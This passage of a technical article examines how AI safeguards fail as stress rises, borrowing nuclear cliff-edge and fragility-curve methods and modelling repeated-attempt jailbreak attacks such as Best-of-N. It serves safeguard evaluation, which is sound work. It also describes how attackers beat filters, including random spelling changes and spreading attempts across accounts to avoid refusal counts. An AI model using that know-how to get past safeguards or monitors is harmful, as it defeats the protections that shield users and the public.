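# Measuring cliff-edge and graceful degradation in AI safeguards

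## What a degradation curve shows

A degradation curve plots how often an AI safeguard fails against how difficult its conditions are. Difficulty might be measured by how many times an attacker tries, how long a conversation runs, or how little the developer tested the user's language. Developers and researchers usually publish only one point on the curve, the failure rate at a single level of difficulty. The rest of the curve shows whether failures increase gradually or suddenly as conditions get worse, which can differ between two safeguards with the same published score.

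### Safeguards and their two errors

A safeguard is any measure against harmful use or behaviour of an AI system. This is slightly broader than the definition in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which covers technical measures that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Three kinds matter here. Refusal training makes the model decline harmful requests. A filter is a separate classifier that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. A monitor reviews activity and raises an alarm. It can be another model, a person, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Developers often combine these safeguards because none is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a typical combination as a safety-trained model with input and output filters and a content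 monitor.

Each kind of safeguard can make two errors. It can miss harm, as when the model answers a dangerous question, the filter lets the answer through, or the monitor raises no alert. It can also give a false alarm, as when a chemistry student gets a refusal or a reviewer spends ten minutes on an innocent conversation. With a filter, the developer can trade one error against the other by moving the cut-off, the score above which the filter blocks a response. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tried many combinations of cut-offs and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks (methods for getting around safeguards) while keeping false alarms under fixed limits.

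Both errors are measurable on a working system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a newer version of these filters flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the older one. On a million exchanges, that is 500 interruptions instead of 3,800. To measure missed harm, they counted serious breaches per thousand queries from paid attackers. The rate was 0.0187 for the older design and 0.0089 for an intermediate design that read each answer together with the question.

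Most published curves show only missed harm, which can mislead. If a filter blocks more of everything as inputs get longer, its missed-harm curve stays flat while it blocks too many harmless inputs to be useful. Testers therefore have to hold the false-alarm rate fixed as the stress increases, or plot it as a second curve.

### The terms

A degradation curve plots a safeguard's failure rate against a stress variable. The stress variable is the quantity that a tester raises during a test, such as the number of attempts, the hours of expert work, or the length of an input. When the stress comes from an attacker, the failure rate is usually called the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole argument on a closely related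 curve. Each member of a hired attack team produces a line that relates the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled.

The failure threshold is the stress at which the failure rate reaches a stated level. The level must be reported with the threshold, since the same filter's 1% and 50% thresholds can be far apart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, treats crossing such a threshold as a sign of a deficiency in the controls, but not as proof by itself that a catastrophe follows. If a test ends before the failure rate reaches the stated level, the result is censored, meaning it shows only that the threshold lies beyond the stress reached.

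Margin is the distance between the stress expected in use and the failure threshold. If a filter reaches a 1% miss rate at inputs of 64,000 words and users rarely send more than 16,000, the margin is two doublings.

A cliff edge (the term comes from nuclear safety) is a point where a small rise in stress causes a large rise in failure. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls the corresponding property brittleness, a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance once events push a system past what it can handle. Graceful degradation is a decline in proportion to the stress that leaves some useful protection and time to notice. The natural way to judge whether a change is "small" or "large" is by the effort it takes an attacker. Going from 100 attempts to 200 takes an attacker with a script almost no extra effort, while going from 100 hours of expert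 work to 200 takes weeks. The same steep curve is therefore much more alarming when stress is measured in scripted attempts than in hours of expert work.

### The logistic curve

Two numbers are enough to describe many curves of this kind. The usual choice is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near zero, climbs, and levels off near one:

logit p = a + k · log₂(stress)

Here p is the failure rate, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds of failure, p/(1 − p). A failure rate of 1% has a logit of about −4.6, and a failure rate of 50% has a logit of 0. The slope k is measured in logits per doubling, because each doubling of the stress adds 1 to log₂(stress) and therefore k to the logit, which multiplies the odds of failure by e^k. The intercept a is the logit at a stress of one unit. With k unchanged, a higher a means that the safeguard reaches every failure level at a lower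 stress. The value of a depends on the unit, and a convenient choice is the tested stress, which makes a the logit of the published failure rate.

Suppose two filters each miss 1% of attacks (a logit of −4.6) at the stress level their developers tested. The gradual filter has a slope of 1.1 logits per doubling of stress, and the steep filter has a slope of 5.0. After one doubling, the gradual filter's logit is −4.6 + 1.1 = −3.5, a miss rate of about 3%. The steep filter's is −4.6 + 5.0 = 0.4, a miss rate of about 60%.

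| Stress relative to the test | Gradual filter misses | Steep filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.3% | 0.007% |
| Same | 1% | 1% |
| 2 times | 3% | 60% |
| 4 times | 8% | 99.6% |
| 8 times | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 16 times | 45% | over 99.9% |

An operator who sees only the 1% miss rate cannot tell these filters apart. An easier test would be more misleading. At half the stress, the steep filter misses about one attack in 15,000 and the gradual filter misses about one in 300, so an operator choosing by that result would pick the steep one.

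Published scores often have this form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts how often prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads) succeeded within ten attempts against major models. The rates fell between May 2024 and August 2025, but each model has only one data point, at ten attempts. Results for one version of an attack are also a poor guide to results for other versions. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the best single configuration had a success rate 18 to 33 percentage points below that of all the tested configurations combined. Rankings of attacks are unstable too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one attack went from 32 points ahead of another to 50 points behind when they changed the number of responses each could use, though they also changed how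 the first attack searched.

A defence can change *a*, *k*, or both. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) tested a defence for robots that take instructions through a language model, raising the attack rate in steps from 0.3 to 1.0. The defence improved results at every step, but performance still fell as the attack rate rose. The curve moved without flattening, roughly as it would if only *a* had changed. By contrast, *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026), a study of robots with brain-inspired computing, claims that its defence changed the slope as well as the failure point. At the strongest of three settings of one attack, 93.5% of attacks succeeded without the defence and 35.4% with it. A shift in *a* alone could also produce those two figures, so the claim about slope has to rest on the weaker settings in the same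 sweep.

The best-studied case of fitting a logistic curve to real data concerns AI abilities, not safeguards. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used a method from human psychometrics to fit AI agents' success rates against the time a skilled person needs for each task. They describe the fit as fairly good. Tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time, which implies a slope of only 0.5 to 0.7 logits per doubling of task length. They warn that they had too little data to measure success rates as high as 95% with any confidence. This is a problem for safeguards, where the relevant threshold may be a failure rate of 1% or less.

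Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed an enlarged version of these data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and let the line bend. Their equation is the one above with the sign of the slope reversed, because it models success instead of failure. They found that difficulty for the AI systems barely increased between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rose in nearly a straight line elsewhere. The ordinary logistic fit had drawn a straight line through the flat stretch as well. They add that the line may not hold for tasks longer than those in the data.

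For a safeguard, the same mistake could hide a cliff, because a fitted k is an average over the tested range and can obscure a short steep stretch between two test levels. The raw failure rates are therefore worth plotting next to the fitted line. Some summaries also assume less about the curve's shape. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) plots how often forged evidence fools an automated security checker against the fraction of the evidence that the attacker may write. It summarises the curve by the area underneath and by a breakpoint, the smallest fraction at which the error rate has made half of its total rise. The breakpoint helps to locate a jump, which the area alone would not do, because a slow climb and a sudden late jump can enclose the same area.

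### Why the shape matters to an operator

The most obvious difference is how much warning the operator gets. Suppose attackers' effort doubles every three months. The gradual filter then takes about a year to go from missing 1% of attacks to missing half. The steep filter takes less than three months, and an operator who checks quarterly would see a miss rate of 1% at one review and 60% at the next.

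How much warning an operator needs depends on how long a correction takes and how quickly a failed safeguard leads to harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that works across a wide range of harmful requests on a given system, suddenly defeats all safeguards. With their example settings, the estimated risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because novices need a long time to carry out a harmful project even with help. The hypothetical developer had promised to respond within one month, which was soon enough. A safeguard can therefore fail suddenly without harm rising suddenly. But the three months come from a toy model of a slow kind of harm, and Clymer and colleagues say a one-month response would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

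The shape of the curve also determines how much margin an operator should leave, because nobody knows exactly how much stress a safeguard will face in real use. If the operator's estimate is too low by a factor of two, the gradual filter misses 3% of attacks instead of 1%, which is perhaps tolerable. The steep filter loses most of its protection after the same error, so the operator would want to keep the expected stress at or below half the level at which that filter misses 1% of attacks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a similar rule, modelled on international banking standards that require more capital for riskier assets. Systems whose safety degrades under pressure would need larger buffers, in the form of more testing, more independent audits and slower deployment. The proposal has no tested formula, and the size of the buffer would still have to come from a measured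 curve.

A gradual decline can still be dangerous because it is hard to notice. An operator sees the attacks a filter blocks but few of the ones it misses. When the gradual filter goes from missing 1% of attacks to missing 8%, the attacks blocked per hundred drop from 99 to 92, and ordinary variation in traffic can easily hide that change. A drop from 99 to 40 is much harder to overlook. With 1,000 harmful requests a day, a filter that misses 3% for 300 days unnoticed lets through 9,000 of them. A filter that suddenly starts missing 60% and is repaired within a week lets through at most 4,200. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to stay aware of the current risk and respond to it promptly, and they recommend that attack teams keep testing for as long as the system is in use.

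Conversely, a cliff may be acceptable if it lies far beyond any realistic stress. If the steep filter's 1% threshold were at a thousand times the expected stress, about ten doublings away, its behaviour past that point would hardly matter. But what counts as realistic can change after release, when a much larger group of people looks for ways around the safeguards and may share what they find.

### Three families of stress

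The stresses examined here fall into three groups. One is attacker effort, which includes repeated attempts, skilled work, and changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

Load is the amount of material a safeguard has to handle. It can rise without any hostile intent, as when inputs or conversations get longer or traffic gets heavier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that human oversight is often impractical where decisions come too fast, as in chat applications with millions of users. A safeguard that cannot produce a result in time must either let the activity through (failing open), so that overload shows up as missed harm, or block it (failing closed), so that overload shows up as false alarms.

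Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a safeguard and the data it receives in use. The same report cites findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. This family fits the logistic formula worst, because there is no agreed way to say that one language is twice as far from the training data as another. The families also overlap. An attacker who translates a harmful request into Swahili is both making an effort and shifting the data, so a tester who wants to know which of the two broke the safeguard also has to try requests from ordinary Swahili speakers.

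## How engineers test for sudden failure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes the international standards for nuclear safety, defines a "cliff edge effect" as severely abnormal conditions caused by "an abrupt transition from one status of a facility ..." after a small change in a parameter or an input. For example, a plant behind a dike stays dry if the river stops ten centimetres below the top, but if the river rises another twenty centimetres, water may reach the pumps, the switchgear and the backup generators within an hour.

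That definition concerns the state of one facility and contains no probabilities. The IAEA's 2024 technical report *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* adds a version that fits a degradation curve. In this version, the probability of failure rises abruptly when the hazard gets slightly worse. The definition also covers any sudden event that disables several key safety functions together, so that the plant cannot return to a safe state.

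### The requirement after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled most of its emergency power, and three reactors melted down. The plant's defences were designed for a smaller wave. Engineers design every nuclear plant to withstand earthquakes, floods and storms up to a chosen severity, called the plant's design basis.

The IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, the design standard that the agency revised after the accident, requires equipment important to safety to have an adequate margin against the hazards in the design basis. It also requires the design to avoid cliff edges. Equipment that is the last defence against a large or early release of radioactivity must also have an adequate margin against natural hazards worse than the design basis.

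According to Poghosyan (2025), in *IAEA Specific Safety Requirements SSR-2/1(Rev.1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, the revision consisted of a small set of amendments because the agency's review found no significant weakness in the earlier text. But the standard gives no figure for an "adequate" margin. In a 2024 report, the IAEA acknowledges that its publications offer "very little quantitative guidance" on this and tries to supply some.

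### The European stress tests

Two weeks after the accident, European heads of government called for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU. *Nuclear safety stress tests*, a summary by the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), describes the resulting tests as targeted reassessments of safety margins. Operators did these reassessments on paper, using existing engineering studies and, where no study existed, their own judgement.

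*Belgian Stress Tests Specifications* (2011), the version from Belgium's nuclear regulator, FANC, sets out the procedure in detail. For a flood, the operator first gives the water level in the design basis, the reasons for choosing it, and any known ways the plant falls short of its design. The operator then considers higher and higher water until severe damage to the fuel becomes unavoidable, and notes which buildings and equipment flood first. The difference between the two levels is the margin. The operator must also report any cliff edge along the way and suggest changes that would prevent it. The procedure for earthquakes is the same, with ground acceleration in place of water level, except that the operator also checks whether an earthquake stronger than the plant was built for could break a dam or dike and add a flood.

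In another part of the exercise, operators assumed that their defences failed one after another, however unlikely that was. The plant lost the electricity grid, then its ordinary backup generators, then any other source of power. At each stage, the operator reported how long the fuel could last without outside help. Under the Belgian rules, no heavy equipment could reach the site by road, rail or water for 72 hours, and light portable equipment could arrive only after the first 24. The stress variable in this test is time, and the cliff edge might be the moment the batteries run out.

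Olkiluoto 1 and 2 in Finland, which depend on electric pumps to cool the core, had one of the shortest times. If they lost all power and the staff took no countermeasures, the core would begin to heat up within 30 to 40 minutes, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The estimate rests on conservative assumptions, and Forsmark 1 and 2 in Sweden had the same result. Help that takes a day to arrive would come too late. The recommendation for all plants was to have enough time to restore the lost function without depending only on staff following procedures.

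The margins for natural hazards were harder to compare. ENSREG (2012) found that countries had checked their plants against the design basis fairly well, but that they differed significantly in how they assessed natural hazards. They also had difficulty with margins and cliff edges beyond the design basis. The French regulator ASN reports that the operator EDF studied its plants up to 1.5 times the design earthquake. If a plant shows no failure by the end of such a study, the result is censored, meaning that the plant's margin could be anything above 50%.

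Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that the tests left out ageing and design faults. The Belgian operators had to report known deviations from the design, which answers part of the complaint. But an undiscovered fault makes the real threshold closer than the documented one.

### Fragility curves

The stress tests looked for a single level at which a plant loses a safety function. Seismic engineers often work with a whole curve. A fragility curve gives the probability that a component, or an entire plant, fails at each strength of shaking:

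P(failure at a) = Φ(ln(a/A)/β)

Here a is the peak acceleration of the ground, measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity. A is the median capacity, the acceleration at which the probability of failure is 50%. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1.645) is 5%. β is the spread, and a smaller β makes the curve steeper. The curve is S-shaped, much like the logistic curve.

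In practice, engineers split the spread into two parts. The first, βR, represents randomness, because two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration shake a building differently. The second, βU, represents the engineers' uncertainty about A, because they do not know exactly how strong the concrete and soil are or how large the errors in their calculations are.

From these numbers they compute a plant's "high confidence of low probability of failure" capacity, or HCLPF. This is the acceleration at which they are 95% confident that the chance of failure is no more than 5%:

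HCLPF = A · exp(−1.645(βR + βU))

The formula combines two steps. For a plant with A = 0.9 g, βR = 0.25 and βU = 0.35, engineers first replace the median with a pessimistic value that they are 95% sure the true median exceeds. This is 0.9 × exp(−1.645 × 0.35), or about 0.51 g. They then move down the pessimistic curve to the acceleration at which only 5% of earthquakes would cause failure. This multiplies the result by exp(−1.645 × 0.25) and gives about 0.34 g, so they credit the plant with little more than a third of the acceleration it has an even chance of surviving.

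Engineers keep the two spreads separate partly because research can reduce only one of them, βU. If tests of the concrete cut βU from 0.35 to 0.15 and the median estimate stays the same, the HCLPF capacity rises from 0.34 g to 0.47 g, even though the plant is no stronger. More study of the plant would not reduce βR, because it would not make the next earthquake more predictable.

The other reason is that mistakes about A do not average out. A plant that is weaker than its designers believe is weaker in every earthquake, and so are any other plants built from the same drawings. In the example, the chance of failure at the HCLPF capacity is about 1 in 25,000 on the best-estimate curve and 1 in 20 on the pessimistic one. If the engineers merged the two spreads into one, √(βR² + βU²) = 0.43, they would get a single figure of about 1%, which would not show how much the result depends on what they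 do not know.

### When a steep curve counts as a cliff

The merged curve is still useful for finding cliffs. As a simple check, the IAEA report proposes dividing the acceleration at which the merged curve reaches 10% by the HCLPF capacity, which is close to the curve's 1% point. For a whole plant with a typical merged spread of 0.3, the ratio is about 1.4. A lower ratio means that the probability of failure rises unusually fast, and analysts should look for the cause. The value of 0.3 comes from experience, and assessments of 18 American plants support it.

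The same arithmetic works for the two filters compared earlier. The gradual filter goes from missing 1% of attacks to missing 10% when the stress rises 4.5-fold. The steep filter needs a rise of only 1.39-fold, so it would narrowly fail the check. An ordinary nuclear plant therefore has a curve about as steep as the steep filter's. Regulators can accept such a curve because the plant should rarely, if ever, experience the shaking at which the curve begins to rise.

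A plant's curve can be steep because one event disables many things at once, as when an earthquake liquefies the soil under the whole site. The curve then approaches a vertical step, although it may level off below 100% because the ground can sink only so far. A curve can also be steep because the small failure chances of many components combine. Suppose the plant fails if any one of twenty independent components fails. If each has a 0.5% chance of failing, the plant's chance is about 10%. If slightly stronger shaking raises each component's chance to 3%, the plant's chance rises to about 46%. None of the twenty component curves looks like a cliff, so analysts have to examine the curve for the whole plant.

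How much margin a plant needs also depends on how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get stronger. Suppose a regulator wants earthquake damage to be ten times rarer than the design earthquake. At some sites, an earthquake that rare is only 1.6 times as strong as the design earthquake. There, with the typical spread, the IAEA report's formula requires an HCLPF capacity no higher than the design earthquake, though the report recommends a minimum margin anyway. At a site where the rarer earthquake is 5.6 times as strong, the plant needs a capacity of three times the design earthquake.

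### Testing products until they fail

Electronics manufacturers can test a product until it breaks, which reactor operators cannot do. In a step-stress test, an engineer raises the stress in stages, holds it at each stage, and checks whether the product still works. The best-known form is highly accelerated life testing, in which the engineer applies heat, cold and vibration, first separately and then together. Software engineers do something similar when they raise the traffic to a server until it slows down or crashes.

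Engineers use the test to find two limits. Suppose a circuit board rated for 50 °C stops responding at 95 °C but works again once it has cooled. Its operating limit is 95 °C. If the engineer keeps raising the temperature and a component fails permanently at 120 °C, that is the destruction limit. The engineer usually finds the part responsible, replaces or shields it, and continues the test to find the weak points in order and decide which are worth fixing.

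The difference between the limits matters for AI safeguards too. A monitor that falls behind during a surge in traffic has passed an operating limit, and it catches up when the traffic drops. If someone publishes a working jailbreak or steals the model's weights, the protection does not come back when the attack stops. A single failure rate would not distinguish between these failures, so testers should also record whether the safeguard recovered and how long it took.

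A weakness of step-stress tests is that damage carries over from one level to the next. A board that has survived five rounds of heating may fail in the sixth because of accumulated damage. Engineers either model that damage or use a fresh unit at each level. A tester can avoid this problem with an AI model by restoring it to its original state between levels, which is easy to do. But if the same people attack at every level, they remember what worked earlier, so the later results reflect both greater effort and greater experience.

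### Brittleness at the boundary

All these methods require someone to choose which stress to increase. David Woods's work on brittleness instead starts from events that nobody planned for. He argues that every system has finite resources, so it can competently handle only a limited range of situations. Eventually something falls outside that range, and a brittle system collapses.

Woods calls the opposite quality graceful extensibility, the ability to extend capacity when something unexpected happens. Graceful degradation, by contrast, describes how performance declines with the resources already in place. An emergency department shows graceful extensibility if it calls in extra staff when most of its beds are full. It will cope much better with a bus crash than a department with the same number of beds that waits until the last one fills.

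A filter with fixed weights and a fixed cut-off cannot stretch in this way, but the team that runs it can lower the cut-off, suspend accounts, withdraw a feature or train a replacement. To measure this ability, a tester would compare the time between the first warning and the failure threshold with the time the team needs to act. The 30 to 40 minutes at Olkiluoto are a measurement of the first interval. This ability is harder to test than a fragility curve because a planned test can only partly surprise the team. Unannounced drills are probably the closest substitute for a real surprise.

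### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference from earthquakes is that attackers adapt. The randomness term βR averages over the ways an earthquake of a given strength might shake a building, but an attacker can search for the worst case. Attackers who find one weakness closed also look for another, whereas raising a dike does not make the next flood more likely to come through a drainage tunnel. A fragility curve for a filter therefore describes the filter together with a particular group of attackers and the methods they knew at the time, and one new method can move the whole curve.

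Nuclear engineers also plan for deliberate attacks, mostly without using probabilities. FANC added terrorism to the Belgian stress tests and told operators to consider an aircraft hitting the worst possible place. According to the IAEA report, the usual notion of a design margin may not apply where a hazard has no meaningful frequency. The regulator instead specifies an extreme scenario and what must survive it, for instance one complete set of safety equipment. A developer could similarly test whether a chatbot's monitor still raises an alarm within an hour when an attacker already has a method that defeats both the refusal training and the output filter. Clymer and colleagues take this approach in their simulation of a universal jailbreak.

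Extrapolation is weaker for AI too. Structural engineers can estimate the effects of shaking that no plant has experienced, because they can calculate the forces on a steel frame and test individual components on a shaking table. No comparable theory predicts how a filter's miss rate changes between ten hours of expert effort and a thousand. AI developers also lack a collection of measured curves from which to take a typical spread, as the IAEA could from its 18 plants.

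The lack of natural units is a limited obstacle, because engineers already use measures that are partly conventional. Water level in metres has an obvious meaning, but peak ground acceleration is partly a convention, and engineers sometimes use a measure tied to how a building vibrates instead. Any effect the chosen measure misses becomes part of the spread. Expert hours can work the same way, with differences in skill counted as part of βR. But testers cannot yet agree even on how to order levels of distance from the training data, so for that measure a list of named scenarios is more honest than a curve.

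Common causes of failure matter as much in AI safeguards as in reactors. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. But if a developer trained both on the same examples, they may miss the same attacks, and the combined rate could be close to 1%. Testers can check for this by recording which attacks get past each filter and counting how many get past both.

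The HCLPF calculation also works for AI safeguards if the testers resemble the attackers. Suppose hired experts need a median of 40 hours to break a filter, with βR = 0.6 for the differences between experts and βU = 0.4 for uncertainty, because the developer tested only a few of them. The HCLPF capacity is 40 × exp(−1.645 × (0.6 + 0.4)), or 7.7 hours. The developer can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of such experts would break the filter within that time. If the small sample is the only source of uncertainty, hiring four times as many experts would halve βU and raise the capacity to 10.7 hours.

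The 5% failure rate used for nuclear plants is too high here, though. A plant may never experience an earthquake as strong as its HCLPF capacity, but a popular AI service could face a thousand capable attackers in a month. At a 5% rate, fifty of them would get through, and even one could help others do the same by sharing the method. Lowering the allowed failure rate to 1 in 1,000, with βU still at 0.4, reduces the capacity from 7.7 hours to 3.2. That lower figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve's tail, which a test with a few dozen experts cannot check.

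## Repeated attempts by an attacker

The easiest way to put more stress on a safeguard is to try again. Chatbots' answers are partly random, so a request that a model refuses ninety-nine times may succeed on the hundredth. An attacker can also change the wording slightly each time, and a script can make thousands of attempts unattended. The stress variable is N, the number of attempts allowed for each harmful request. The failure rate is ASR@N, the share of requests that get a harmful answer in at least one of N attempts.

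### One request

Suppose each attempt at one request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 63% within 100, and more than 99.9% within 1,000.

This curve has no cliff edge. Doubling N can at most double the chance of success, because the second half of the attempts is as likely to succeed as the first, and sometimes both halves succeed. The same limit applies to an average over many requests. The steep filter described earlier went from missing 1% of attacks to missing 60% after one doubling, a jump that independent attempts can't produce. To raise the chance of success from 1% to 10%, an attacker needs at least ten times as many attempts.

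Scripting makes attempts so easy that an attacker can raise the number of attempts, N, by a factor of a thousand in an afternoon. At a 1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker fails 99 times on average before the first success. An operator who counts refusals per account may notice these failures, unless the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts.

### Many requests with unequal chances

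A test set contains many harmful requests, and some are much harder to get through than others. The average success rate of single attempts conceals this. Here are three imaginary safeguards that all have an ASR@1 of 9%:

| How the 9% arises | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 9% chance | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| Half have an 18% chance, half have none | 9% | 43% | 50% |
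| 9% always succeed, the rest never do | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Real safeguards differ in this way too. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. SAGE, which has the model assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts. The other defence, a separate filter, stopped 95.6%, so it let through about twenty times as many. Yet the attacker succeeded at least once on 12 requests under SAGE and 10 under the filter.

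The filter failed on only ten requests, so if 4.4% of all attempts succeeded, attempts at those ten must have succeeded 44% of the time on average. Under SAGE, attempts at the twelve broken requests succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attacker with one attempt would therefore do much better against the filter, but an attacker with a hundred would do about equally well against either.

As a rule of thumb, after a large number N of attempts, an attacker has broken most requests whose chance of success per attempt is well above 1/N and few of those whose chance is well below it. The share of requests still unbroken is therefore close to the share whose chance is below about 1/N. ASR@10,000 depends mainly on how many requests have a chance of around one in ten thousand or less, and a test with one attempt per request provides almost no information about those requests.

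| Success chances near zero | Share of requests still unbroken as N grows |
|---|---|
| Some requests have no chance at all | Levels off above zero |
| The share of requests with a chance below x shrinks like x^α | Falls like N^(−α), a power law |
| That share shrinks faster than any power of x | Falls faster than any power law |
| No request has a chance below some minimum | Falls exponentially |

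Most of the disagreement in the research is about which row describes real models.

### The power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) provided the first large set of measurements in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, randomly changing the spelling and capitalization each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. With altered versions, it gave harmful answers to 41% of them within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. A run of 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

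The results for many models roughly followed the formula

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in N multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a b of about 0.28, which makes the factor about 0.53. Another tenfold increase, to 100,000 attempts, would raise the success rate to about 88%. When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR@N, so the share of unbroken requests falls roughly in proportion to N^(−b).

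Hughes and colleagues tested whether the formula could make predictions by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecasting the final success rates, in most cases at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points across text, images and audio. They were consistently too low for models with high final success rates, and attacks on GPT-4o came to succeed more often than the power law implied.

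Two of their other findings support the idea that each request has its own chance of success. Requests that were hard to get past one model were usually hard to get past the others, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. When they resubmitted an altered text request that had already worked, it worked again only about 30% of the time, so the attacker had mostly been lucky rather than found an alteration that works reliably.

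### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

The power law had been observed but not explained. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derived it from how the chances of success vary across requests. The paper's method, SABER, assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero.

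With this assumption, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is a product of N fractions:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

The first fraction is the chance that the first attempt fails. The second is the chance that the next attempt also fails, given that the first did, and so on. The fractions creep towards 1 because the easy requests break early and leave the hard ones behind. For large N, the product simplifies to a power law, which gives

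ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The part in square brackets is constant for a given attack and model, so α alone determines how fast the unbroken share falls.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. The mean chance is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, and the constant is 1.69. For 100 attempts, the approximation gives 1 − 1.69 × 100^(−0.4), or 73%, and the exact product gives 74%. The table compares this mix with a set of identical requests that has the same mean.

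| Attempts | Identical requests | Beta(0.4, 4) mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |

In the mixed set, a request that has survived 99 attempts has a 0.4% chance of breaking on the next one, compared with 9% on the first attempt. A tester who assumed that all requests were equally easy to break would badly overestimate how many would break within 100 attempts. If testing stopped at 100, the tester might conclude that a quarter of the requests were safe, although most of those would break within 10,000.

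To estimate α and β, a tester makes, say, 100 attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the values that make those counts most likely. A simpler method would take each request's observed success rate as its true chance. But a request with no successes in 100 attempts would then get a chance of exactly zero, and the forecast would treat it as unbreakable forever. Feng and colleagues avoid this by fitting all the counts together. Their preferred forecast then starts from the measured ASR@n, where n is the number of attempts in the test, and uses only α to extend it:

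ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

If a test finds 74% at 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.26 × 0.40, or about 90%.

The researchers tested the method on twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges that decided which answers were harmful. They made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 requests, fitted the Beta distribution to random samples of 100 attempts, and compared the forecasts for 1,000 attempts with the measured rates. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The paper's introduction gives the error as 1.25 points, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve results.

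The average includes two cases where the attack had succeeded on every request or nearly every one, so there was little left to predict. The largest error was 6 percentage points, with a forecast of 83% and a measured rate of 89%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their errors tend to be underestimates, which are more dangerous for a developer than overestimates. They also checked whether the Beta distribution fitted the counts, and it passed in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, unusually many requests had success rates near 0 or near 1.

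The same formula can estimate a failure threshold. Its estimates of the 95% threshold for three combinations, based on tests with 200 attempts per request, were 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The measured thresholds were 484, 320 and 223. Feng and colleagues write that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite. Ten times as many attempts leave 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken when α is 0.4, and 10% when α is 1.

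A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of succeeding, so ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. If a safeguard blocks some requests completely, the curve levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that adds a parameter for the share of requests that are always blocked. That share is hard to estimate from a short test. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt will fail all of its first 100 attempts 99% of the time, so it will usually look the same as one that is always blocked.

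### When two attacks change places

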